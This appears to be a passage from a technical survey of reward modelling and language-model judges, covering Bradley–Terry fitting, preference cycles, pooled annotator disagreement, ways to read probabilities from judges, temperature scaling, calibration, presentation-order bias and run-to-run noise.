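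Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data with 16 contexts and 16 responses. They started with preferences that followed a known score function, then added small cycles that changed the probabilities but not each response's win total, so the best-fitting scores stayed the same. They trained on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons. As the sample grew, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10 without the cycles and from 0.25 to 0.07 with them. The average error in the probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 without the cycles, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 with them. More data brought the scores closer to the best fit in both cases, but with the cycles even the best-fitting scores gave the wrong probabilities. The experiment confirms the mechanism but can't measure how large the error is for real annotators, because the researchers chose the size of the cycles.

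### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is correct, an ordering estimated from a finite dataset may be inaccurate. Pukdee and colleagues trace this to two quantities, one of which is a pair's margin, the true gap between the scores of its two outputs. An estimate orders the pair correctly if its error in the gap is smaller than the margin, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is large.

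Connectivity, written λ, describes how well the training comparisons cover the comparisons that matter later. Any two score functions that training could produce can be compared by the average squared difference between their score gaps, computed once over the training pairs and once over the test pairs. λ is the smallest ratio of the training average to the test average that any two functions give. If λ is close to zero, two functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and disagree badly on the test pairs. With one free score per item and a uniform test, λ is zero exactly when the items fall into groups with no comparisons between them. This is the case from the previous section in which the data can't rank one group against another.

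The two quantities combine in a bound that holds with high probability when the model is correct:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with margin at least k) − D · C / (k²λ),  for any k > 0

Here D is a constant, and C grows as the network becomes more flexible and shrinks as the amount of data increases. In synthetic tests, the researchers varied how they sampled the rejected responses. Connectivity peaked at about 4 near uniform sampling and fell below 0.04 when the rejected responses were almost always very bad or almost always very good. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

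They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. Each model was a linear layer on top of a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and a strong reward model relabeled them.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
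| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit, has the smallest margins but beats both datasets that emphasise safety, and its higher connectivity would explain why. UltraFeedback does best, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. Four datasets are limited evidence, though. UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test, and PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite being lower on both measures. The margins in the table are also estimates from the fitted models, because nobody knows the true scores.

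### People who disagree

A dataset can contain a cycle even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank the outputs A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Pooling their choices gives the cycle above.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied such pooling under the name of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the judge, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that the fitted scores rank outputs by their average win rate against the alternatives, which voting theorists call the Borda count. At the maximum of the likelihood, each output's expected wins equal its actual wins. If every pair appears equally often, an output with a higher score has more expected wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The theorem assumes this uniform sampling,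 unlimited data, and that each output's score can be fitted independently. Real training data meet none of these conditions exactly, so the result is only a rough guide to what reward models do.

Ranking by average win rate can overrule a majority. Suppose annotators choose among three answers to the egg question: A gives only the time, B adds a sentence of explanation, and C is the long essay on chemistry. Sixty percent are in a hurry and rank them A, B, C, while the other forty percent are curious and rank them B, C, A.

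| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both alternatives by a clear majority, but B has the highest average win rate. The fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so the model gives A a 0.42 probability of being preferred to B, although 60% of people prefer A. If the developers had left out C, A would have come first. The hurried annotators could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting.

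Whether B is the wrong winner is debatable, since nobody ranks it last. A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, while some low-income students lose information they need to afford college. The fitted order does match the order of average benefit if the disagreement adds independent random noise of the same kind to every output's value. But the researchers prove that no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The limit comes from the data, so replacing Bradley–Terry with a better model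 would not remove it.

They also found effects of pooling in HH-RLHF, where some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on pairs of a safe response and a harmful one that a jailbreak prompt had elicited. The model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful response in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness alone in 4%, and the combined model in 25%. They then trained models that output a distribution of scores for each response, so that disagreement appears as a wide spread. Judging responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution cut the rate to 13% for the better of two versions, with 66% accuracy on helpfulness, against 68% for the ordinary combined model.

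### Whether only the ordering matters

The errors so far are partly errors in probabilities, which some uses of a judge don't need. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model need only be order-consistent, meaning that it ranks any two outputs as the true reward does. For example, best-of-N sampling generates N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. Squaring or doubling positive scores changes the Bradley–Terry probabilities but not which answer is kept. If they are right, maximising the preference likelihood solves a harder problem than necessary for such uses.

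Sun and colleagues' alternative splits each preference pair into two examples, one labeled a winner and the other a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single output, and the log-odds it assigns to "winner" serve as the score. They compared the two approaches in over 12,000 runs, using existing reward models as simulated annotators and best-of-500 sampling as the test. The classifier generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so a mismatch between the model and the preferences can't explain its losses. The runs show that using the correct formula doesn't guarantee the best ranking when data are limited and noisy.

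The argument from ordering is weaker when training uses the size of the scores. The solution to the penalised reward problem in the previous section multiplies an output's probability by e^(r/β). With β = 1, a score gap of 1.386 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by four, relative to the reference policy. Doubling all the scores multiplies those odds by sixteen, although the ordering is the same. Order consistency also presupposes a true ordering, which does not exist when preferences form a cycle.

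### Models that allow cycles

One way to represent cycles is to let the judge read both outputs together, but comparing K outputs with each other then takes on the order of K² readings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a model that reads each output once and gives it a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version the vectors lie in a plane, and the log-odds that i beats j are:

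s(i, j) = (length of vᵢ) × (length of vⱼ) × sin(angle from vᵢ to vⱼ)

Swapping the outputs reverses the sign of s, as it should. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which vᵢ = (rᵢ, 1), up to a change of scale. The cyclic example needs three vectors of length 0.895, spaced 120 degrees apart. Each s is then 0.693 in the direction of the cycle, which gives the required probability of 2/3. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.637, the lowest attainable value.

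This flexibility has a cost, according to Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. A vector in the plane beats only the outputs in the half-turn ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit into one half-turn. The simplest version therefore can't represent a fourth output that beats all three. Adding dimensions helps, but for any fixed number of them some cycle leaves no room for such a winner. Huang and colleagues propose adding an ordinary score gap to the cyclic term:

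s(i, j) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + (cyclic term)

A large enough r then puts an output above any cycle, because the cyclic term is bounded.

The evidence that these models help on real preferences is mixed. On four datasets that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, their model reached 100% accuracy and Bradley–Terry between 50% and 63%. Any single ranking gets at least one pair in a three-way cycle wrong, so it can reach at most 67% accuracy if the pairs are equally common. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the best vector model scored 82.3% and Bradley–Terry 74.9% with a 2-billion-parameter base model. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. Huang and colleagues used the same two base models on the newer RewardBench 2, where Bradley–Terry scored 70.10%, the vector model 70.08% and the hybrid 70.95% with the larger one.

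These gains don't show that the training data contain cycles, since a model with more outputs may fit better for other reasons. Language-model judges do produce some cycles, as a later section describes. But based on the results so far, a developer who only needs to rank ordinary answers with a large base model has little reason to abandon a single score.

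## How a language-model judge supplies a probability

The objective requires a probability for every preference pair, but a language-model judge that reads a criteria set and two outputs produces text. Developers have four main ways to get a probability from the judge. In the table, A and B are the two outputs, and a call is one run of the model.

| Readout | Probability that A beats B | Calls per pair | What it needs from the model |
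|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict token | q(A) / (q(A) + q(B)) | 1 | Access to token probabilities |
| Stated probability | the number the judge writes | 1 | Text output |
| Sample frequency | n_A / n | n | Text output that varies between runs |
| Separate scores | σ(β(s_A − s_B)) | 2, one per output | A numerical score for a single output |

The methods in the first three rows compare the outputs directly, and they need twice as many judge calls if the judge sees both presentation orders. Developers also have to repeat the calls for every set of criteria they consider, because the criteria are part of the judge's prompt.

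### What a bare verdict costs

As the first section explained, a judge that returns only verdicts has a log-likelihood of minus infinity after a single mistake. Even if it gets 99 of 100 pairs right, it scores lower than a judge that assigns every output a probability of 0.5, which scores −69.3.

One fix is to set a minimum probability. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of seventeen judges, raises any probability below 10⁻⁶ to that value before taking the logarithm. The one mistake then lowers the log-likelihood by 13.8, as much as 20 coin tosses. With a minimum of 0.01, the drop would be 4.6. Another fix is to give every verdict the same confidence, set to the judge's accuracy because that value maximises the likelihood. At a confidence of 0.99, the log-likelihood of the 100 pairs is −5.60. With either fix, the result depends only on how many verdicts are right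 (a later section covers methods that just count them).

### The verdict token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt asks for A or B, these probabilities show how strongly the judge leans before it writes anything. Most vocabularies contain several versions of each letter, for instance with and without a leading space. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, therefore add up all the tokens that express each verdict. Their judge marks single answers YES or NO, but the formula carries over:

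P(A) = Σ q(v) over tokens meaning A / [Σ q(v) over tokens meaning A + Σ q(v) over tokens meaning B]

In the egg example, let A be the short answer. If the model gives a probability of 0.72 to "A", 0.04 to "A" with a space, 0.19 to "B" and 0.05 to everything else, then P(A) = (0.72 + 0.04)/(0.72 + 0.04 + 0.19) = 0.8. If each verdict has a single token, the formula equals σ(log q(A) − log q(B)).

The division can hide a model's failure to give a valid verdict. If the model gave "A" a probability of 0.0008 and "B" 0.0002, the formula would still return 0.8, although the model would almost certainly write something else. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) checks for this by recording the total probability on valid verdicts. The total fell below 0.001 in only 6 of 21,510 judgments, so the problem seems rare when the prompt is clear.

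This readout takes little compute, but not every provider allows it. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use only open-weight models because closed ones do not expose the underlying values. Some commercial interfaces return a short list of the most probable tokens, and Gulati and Wunder mention one that returns at most 20. If the less probable answer letter is missing from the list, *ReGround* (2026), which scores how relevant passages are to a reviewer's comment, falls back on the probability of the letter the model wrote.

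Developers with access to the judge's weights can also train a small classifier on its internal state. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 on one set of science criteria with such a classifier, compared with 0.45 using token probabilities. Macro-F1 averages performance over the "met" and "not met" labels. However, the classifier needs labeled examples, and its weights become part of Φ, so the criteria are no longer the only thing fitted to the data.

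### A probability in words

The judge can also write the probability as a number. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked a judge "What is the probability that A is better than B?" and used the reply as P. This takes one call and works with any model that follows the instruction. Li and colleagues ask for a probability for each label and check that the values sum to 1 within 0.025 and that the verdict is the label with the highest probability. A judge may still write 0 or 1, so the log-likelihood needs a floor here too.

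The stated probability can differ from the token probability. On 490 pairs, Landesberg found that the token probabilities were mostly above 0.8 or below 0.2, while the stated probabilities were more spread out. A later section compares how well each predicts people's choices.

The price of a judgment depends heavily on the judge. Li and colleagues paid about $12.18 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6 Astra with a little reasoning, and $0.044 for JEV, a hosted service that returns label probabilities and no text. The median waits were 1.89 and 0.15 seconds, respectively. Computing the likelihood of one criteria set on 10,000 pairs, with each pair judged in both orders, would cost about $244 with GPT-6 Astra and less than a dollar with JEV. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether a search over hundreds of criteria sets is affordable.

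### Repeated samples

If a provider doesn't return token probabilities, developers can run the judge n times and use the share of runs in which it chooses A as the estimate. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the judge's true probability of choosing A. When p is 0.8, the standard error is 0.1 with 16 runs and 0.01 with 1,600.

Small samples also bring back log 0. If the judge's true probability for the preferred output is 0.2, four samples will all go the other way 41% of the time. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, avoid this by adding half a count to each side. Their judge plays a student choosing between two tutors' answers, and they take four samples from each prompt. The log-odds for one prompt are:

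log [(n_A + ½) / (4 − n_A + ½)]

Four choices out of four then give log-odds of log 9, a probability of 0.9, instead of infinite log-odds. The method uses four prompts per pair, covering both presentation orders and both ways of assigning the labels A and B. Each prompt takes one call and returns four choices, for 16 in total. The method then averages the four log-odds and applies the sigmoid. In about 40% of comparisons, the judge chose the same answer all 16 times. These comparisons all get a probability of exactly 0.9, so the method can't distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one, and no pair can contribute more than log 0.9, or −0.105, to the log-likelihood.

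For a judge that answers immediately, sampling only gives a noisy estimate of the verdict-token probability. It is more useful when the judge writes out its reasoning first. The probability of A is then an average over all the reasoning z that the judge might have written:

P(A) = Σ P(z) · P(A ∣ z),  summing over z

The judge's token probability for A after one piece of reasoning z is P(A ∣ z). Repeated runs produce different reasoning, so the fraction of verdicts for A estimates P(A), the sum of P(z) P(A ∣ z) over all possible z.

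### Separate scores and the Bradley–Terry model

In the last readout, the judge receives the prompt, the criteria and only one output, and returns a score. A pair takes two calls, and there is no presentation order to correct for. Scoring saves more calls as the number of outputs per prompt grows. Eight outputs need 8 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. Checking each criterion separately multiplies the number of calls by the number of criteria.

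For a fixed prompt x and criteria set R, write s_R(x, y) for the score of output y. The readout gives:

P(y ≻ y′) / P(y′ ≻ y) = e^(β s_R(x, y)) / e^(β s_R(x, y′))

This is the ratio condition of the previous section, with h = e^(βs). The judge's preferences therefore follow the Bradley–Terry model by construction and can't form a cycle, however poor the scores are. Changing the criteria changes the scores, but the judge's preferences still follow a Bradley–Terry model. People's preferences may not follow one, and if they form a cycle, separate scores have the projection error already described.

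A judge that compares outputs directly doesn't have to rank them consistently. It may weigh brevity when comparing the short egg answer with the long essay, and completeness when comparing either of them with a third answer. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, so the judge can give 45 independent probabilities, whereas scoring each output separately gives only nine independent differences. Such a judge is an arbitrary preference function, which can represent a real cycle in people's preferences but can also produce cycles that nobody's preferences contain.

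Developers can get one score per output from direct comparisons by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the judge's probabilities. Qian and colleagues call this the soft version, because a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a win and 0.2 of a loss. When the likelihood is maximized, the fitted model's expected number of wins for each output equals the sum of the judge's probabilities that the output wins.

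Some judges score both outputs in a single call. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation library, prompts the judge for two scores from 0 to 10 and sets P = σ(0.3(s_A − s_B)). Unlike separate scoring, this allows cycles, because an output's score can change with the output it is compared to. The short egg answer might get 8 next to the essay and 6 next to a better short answer. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the two scores are not independent, since the judge writes the second with the first already in its context.

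### Averaging over both orders

A direct comparison can depend on which output comes first. Let pᵢⱼ be the judge's probability that i beats j when i comes first, and pⱼᵢ its probability that j beats i when j comes first. These should add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives the short egg answer 0.9 when it comes first, and gives the essay 0.4 when the essay comes first. The sum is 1.3, so the judge has no single probability for the pair. Qian and colleagues average the two estimates of the same event:

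p′ᵢⱼ = ½ [pᵢⱼ + (1 − pⱼᵢ)]

The short answer gets ½(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75 and the essay ½(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.25. The two always sum to 1, because pᵢⱼ and pⱼᵢ cancel when p′ᵢⱼ and p′ⱼᵢ are added. Subtracting pⱼᵢ from 1 is necessary because the letter A refers to a different output after the swap. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) likewise converts every probability so that it refers to the same original answer before comparing conditions.

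Puech and colleagues average log-odds instead. In the example, the log-odds for the short answer are 2.197 and 0.405, which average to 1.301, a probability of 0.786. If coming first adds a constant amount to an output's log-odds, averaging log-odds removes that amount exactly, while averaging probabilities leaves the result a little too close to 0.5. Neither method removes an order effect that varies from pair to pair or prevents cycles.

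The result also depends on whether the judgments from the two presentation orders are combined before or after choosing a verdict. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) takes a verdict from each order, keeps it if the two agree, and otherwise picks a winner at random, which discards the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of discarding this information with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge that could answer better, worse or tied. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely answer in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the two distributions first and then took the most likely answer. This suggests that the stronger preference is informative when the orders disagree.

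### The mean and the mode of a score

One weakness of separate scores is that they often tie. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. On 7,000 pairs, separate scores tied in 59.8% of cases and direct comparison in 3.9%. A tie gives each output a probability of 0.5, so the log loss is 0.693 whichever output the annotator chose. In 3,662 of the pairs that tied on separate scores, the reference labels favored one output, and the same judge picked that output 78.5% of the time when it compared the two directly.

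Token probabilities can break many ties without a direct comparison. A judge asked for a score from 1 to K has a probability for each possible score. Its written score is normally the mode, the most probable value. The mean weights every score by its probability:

s = Σ k · P(k),  for k = 1, …, K

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the judge's score distributions for two answers both have a mode of 5, but their means are 3.84 and 3.31. At β = 1, the difference in means gives a probability of σ(0.53) = 0.63 that the first answer is preferred, whereas comparing the modes gives a tie. When the judge gives an A-or-B verdict, the mode is the verdict itself and the mean is the verdict-token probability.

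Across four judges, two benchmarks and several formats, the mean of the judge's score distribution was more accurate than its mode in 92 of 120 cases. With a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's modal scores for the two answers were equal in 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the preferred answer in 72% of those. With a 99-point scale, the modal scores were equal in 20% of pairs.

Using the mean keeps the Bradley–Terry guarantee, because each output still gets one number. Comparing whole distributions may break it. Suppose three outputs each have three equally likely scores: 2, 4 and 9 for the first, 1, 6 and 8 for the second, and 3, 5 and 7 for the third. All have a mean of 5. If the judge draws one score for each output and the higher score wins, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

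Written reasoning narrows these distributions. Wang and colleagues rescaled the judges' answers to run from 0 to 1 and measured their standard deviation on RewardBench. A brief explanation before the judgment reduced GPT-4o's standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039 when it scored single answers, and from 0.065 to 0.002 when it chose between two. The explanation commits the judge to one line of argument, and the probabilities that follow are conditional on that argument, as in the P(A ∣ z) of the sampling formula. With a standard deviation of 0.002, the judge puts nearly all its probability on one verdict, so each mistake incurs a large loss.

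Reasoning also often lowered accuracy. Judges using mean scores did better without it in 30 of 40 cases, and the Llama judge's accuracy on single-answer scoring rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when it gave a score without reasoning first. But some small judges needed reasoning to compare two answers. Without it, one 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. These results come from older models and one prompt wording per format, so they are weak evidence for a general rule against reasoning. In tests by Li and colleagues, JEV, which writes no reasoning, came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, safety and factual support, but trailed it by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. The gap may reflect other differences between the two models, but these are the tasks where one would expect a judge to need reasoning.

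### Bounded scores and temperature

Many judges score on a fixed scale, such as the share of criteria that an output meets. As with EvoLM's judge in the first section, scores from 0 to 1 without a scale factor keep the probability between σ(−1) = 0.269 and σ(1) = 0.731. Even a judge that gives every preferred output 1 and every rejected output 0 therefore has a log-likelihood of log 0.731 = −0.313 per pair, or −3,133 over 10,000 pairs. This is only slightly better than the −3,251 for a judge that assigns probability 0.9 to its choice in every pair and is wrong on 1,000 of them.

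The remedy is to divide the gap by a positive number T, called the temperature:

P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ ∣ x) = σ((s⁺ − s⁻)/T)

The temperature T is the inverse of the factor β. At T = 0.1, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.99995, so the loss on a perfectly separated pair is close to zero. Lushtaku and colleagues use β = 0.3, which is a temperature of 3.33, and because their scores run to 10, the probability can reach 0.953. A reward model doesn't need a separate temperature because training can widen the range of its scores as far as the data require, but a language-model judge with a fixed scale can't adjust its scores this way.

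Developers can fit T to the preference pairs by maximising the same likelihood. Suppose every gap is 0.5 in size and has the right sign in 80% of pairs. At T = 1 the average loss is 0.574. The best temperature makes σ(0.5/T) equal to 0.8, which gives T = 0.36 and a loss of 0.500, the lowest possible for equal-sized gaps with this accuracy. The log-likelihood is concave in 1/T, so the best T is easy to find. If every gap has the right sign, the best T shrinks towards zero, for the same reason that an undefeated item's score grows without bound.

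Fitting T also makes comparisons between criteria sets fairer. Suppose one set produces scores from 0.1 to 0.9 and another compresses the same pattern into 0.4 to 0.6. If most pairs are in the right order, the first set can have a much higher likelihood at T = 1 only because its gaps are wider. Fitting a separate temperature for each set makes the two likelihoods equal.

The same correction works for direct comparisons, where T divides the log-odds. Qian and colleagues write it as:

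p̃ = p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

With T = 2, a stated probability of 0.99 becomes 0.909, which lowers the log loss for a wrong verdict from 4.61 to 2.39. Temperature never moves a probability across 0.5, so it doesn't change any verdict or the reconstruction accuracy, and it can't break a tie. It also can't help when a judge returns only verdicts, because these amount to probabilities of 0 and 1, whose log-odds are infinite and stay infinite when divided by any T.

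## Whether judges are calibrated, consistent and transitive

Each of these readouts gives a number between 0 and 1, but summing the logarithms of those numbers is informative only if the judge meets certain assumptions. The table lists these assumptions, what fails without each one, and whether that failure also affects reconstruction accuracy (the share of matching verdicts).

| Assumption | What fails without it | Effect on accuracy |
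|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are calibrated | A few confident mistakes dominate the sum, so it no longer measures fit | None, if each probability stays on the same side of 0.5 |
| Presentation order doesn't matter | One pair has two probabilities, so the sum depends on the dataset's layout | Lowers it, mostly on close pairs |
| Repeated runs agree | The same criteria get a different sum each time | Adds noise, mostly on close pairs |
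| Errors are independent across pairs | Multiplying probabilities overstates how much evidence the pairs contain | Leaves the average alone but widens its margin of error |
| Preferences are transitive | No list of scores can reproduce the judge's preferences | At least one error per cycle, if the annotators' preferences form a ranking |

The last assumption matters only to developers who want a score for each output.

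### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if, when it gives an output a 0.8 probability of being better, annotators choose that output 80% of the time. Landesberg tested this on the 490 pairs from the previous section. The test sorted the pairs into five bins by the judge's probability that output A was better, then compared the average probability in each bin with the share of pairs that A won.

| Bin | Written probability: average | A won | Token probability: average | A won |
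|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between the two columns is 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for written ones. This average weights every bin equally, although most of the token probabilities fall in the two outer bins. The odd middle rows, where A wins less often at 0.69 than at 0.31, may therefore be based on few pairs.

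The bottom row shows what overconfidence does to the objective. If every pair in the top token bin had a probability of exactly 0.98, the expected loss per pair would be:

−0.61 log 0.98 − 0.39 log 0.02 = 0.012 + 1.526 = 1.54

A coin toss would have a lower loss, 0.693, even though the judge's verdicts in this bin are mostly right. Nearly all the judge's loss comes from the 39% of pairs that B won, each with a loss of 3.91. A judge that gave 0.61 for every pair in the bin would return the same verdicts with a loss of 0.669. Written probabilities do better in the top bin, with a loss of 0.61, but between 0.6 and 0.8 their loss is 0.80, which is also worse than a coin toss.

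Overconfidence can also make the objective select worse criteria. Suppose one criteria set leads to the right verdict on 80% of pairs, always with a probability of 0.99, and another on 70% of pairs, always with a probability of 0.7. Their average losses are 0.929 and 0.611, so the objective selects the less accurate set. Fitting a separate temperature for each set changes the losses to 0.500 and 0.611, and the objective then selects the more accurate set.

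### Recalibrating on labeled pairs

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, fitted such temperatures for eight judges. Each judge scored about 25,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena on six criteria, in both presentation orders. Kargi and Salinas converted the average score difference s into a probability σ(βs) and chose β to maximise the likelihood of the human votes. The fitted values of β were between 0.36 and 0.60, so every judge would have been overconfident at β = 1. For Qwen3-32B, fitting β reduced the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 0.14 to 0.03.

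They then used the probabilities to estimate each model's Elo rating, which is a rescaled Bradley–Terry score. Calibration brought the gaps between models closer to those in ratings from human votes, reducing the average error from 45.9 points with bare verdicts to 17.9 with calibrated probabilities. It left the models' order almost unchanged, and no judge's rank correlation with the human leaderboard changed by more than 0.012.

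Applying an increasing function to a judge's scores can hardly improve how it ranks outputs, because such a function never reverses the order of two outputs. Landesberg applied a flexible increasing curve to scores that a judge had given each output separately, and agreement with the reference on which output was better rose from 66.3% to 66.5%. A model with additional inputs can reverse the order, but the one in this test overfitted and lowered agreement to 58.8%.

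Recalibration also needs human labels and a score that carries some information about human choices. On French-language data, the fitted β for two Qwen judges fell to about 0.13 because larger score differences barely predicted which response people chose. The probabilities shrank towards 0.5, and the rank correlations fell from 0.85 to 0.66 and from 0.81 to 0.58. For five other judges, the β from the original data worked almost as well on the French data as a newly fitted one. The fit excludes ties, which make up about 40% of the human votes in the main dataset.

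### Presentation order

An order effect changes some verdicts, so it lowers accuracy as well as likelihood. Suppose a judge with no order effect would give the preferred output log-odds of 0.405, a probability of 0.6, and that coming first adds 1 to an output's log-odds. The preferred output then gets a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.36 when it comes second, so the second verdict is wrong. The average loss over the two orders is 0.627, compared with 0.511 without the effect. If the preferred output's log-odds without the effect were 3 instead, the verdict would be right in both orders.

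RewardBench lists the preferred response first in every pair, so a judge that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, randomised the order before testing 21 judges on RewardBench. They also measured order bias on MT-Bench by presenting each pair in both orders and calculating how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger and newer models were mostly less biased, but GPT-5.4, at 0.083, was more biased than the much older GPT-4o, at 0.045.

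This measure can miss reversals, because a judge's bias may average out to zero if it favors the first output on some pairs and the second on others. Counting inconsistent verdicts pair by pair gives higher figures. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, swapping the order of the answers produced an inconsistent verdict 31% of the time on average across eight judges, and 24% of the time for the best judge.

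A model's order bias can change with the task, so developers can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small judges compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Among pairs where the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model favored the text shown first in 97% of the school-text pairs and 3% of the essay pairs. *BayesJudge* (2026) fits an order effect for each of three judges from swapped pairs of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the largest effect, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 of 908 inconsistent cases. In the MT-Bench test by Norman and colleagues, the same model's bias was only 0.041.

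The order of the criteria can also affect the result, because the judge receives R as a list, although the objective treats it as an unordered set. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from one fixed rubric order with rankings balanced over several orders. Even for the least biased judge, the top-ranked response changed 21% to 38% of the time.

Averaging over both presentation orders, as in the previous section, removes a constant order effect but requires twice as many judge calls. If the judge gives an output 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, the average is 0.5, which favors neither output, and the loss on that pair is the same as for a coin toss. Kargi and Salinas averaged both orders for every judge, but Qwen3-32B still did badly on the French data, where its preferred answer changed with the order in 46.8% of comparisons.

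### Repeated runs

Most developers run judges at a sampling temperature of zero (separate from the T that rescales probabilities), which makes the model write its most probable token at every step. In principle, the verdict should then be the same every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested this by running four judges ten times on identical comparisons. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Gemini's changes were concentrated on roughly one comparison in eight, where the rate was about 40%.

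All four judges ran on one cloud platform. The study did not isolate the cause of the noise, but it may be rounding differences when servers process requests in batches. The noise mostly cancelled out in the totals. With Gemini as the judge, no model's overall win or loss against the benchmark's baseline changed across ten runs.

Inconsistent verdicts affect a search over criteria more, because the search compares candidates that may be nearly equal. With a 5% flip rate, two runs of the same criteria on 1,000 pairs differ on about 50 verdicts. If each flip is as likely to correct a verdict as to make it wrong, the number of correct verdicts typically changes by about √50, or 7, which shifts accuracy by 0.7 percentage points. The highest-scoring of several hundred criteria sets is therefore chosen partly by luck.

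Averaging over more runs reduces this noise but does not reduce bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the strongest order biases of all 21 judges, even though both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement across repeated runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly reports that the cheaper judges were almost perfectly repeatable at temperature zero when scoring essays, but the judges' scores were too high or too low in ways specific to each judge. The best judge came closer to the human scores than two trained raters came to each other, but only on one of the four essay sets.

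### Shared errors

The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the individual choices, so each mistake counts as separate evidence. If a judge misreads every question about tax law in the same way, a hundred such pairs contain little more evidence than one. The best-fitting criteria may not change, but the difference between two criteria sets will look more certain than it is.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Ba and colleagues took majority votes from panels of judges on five benchmarks and found error rates between 19% and 37%. On Chatbot Arena pairs, a panel of 17 judges contradicted the human label 34% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge would have to be wrong about 45% of the time to produce that rate. More likely, each judge is wrong less often than that, but they get the same pairs wrong.

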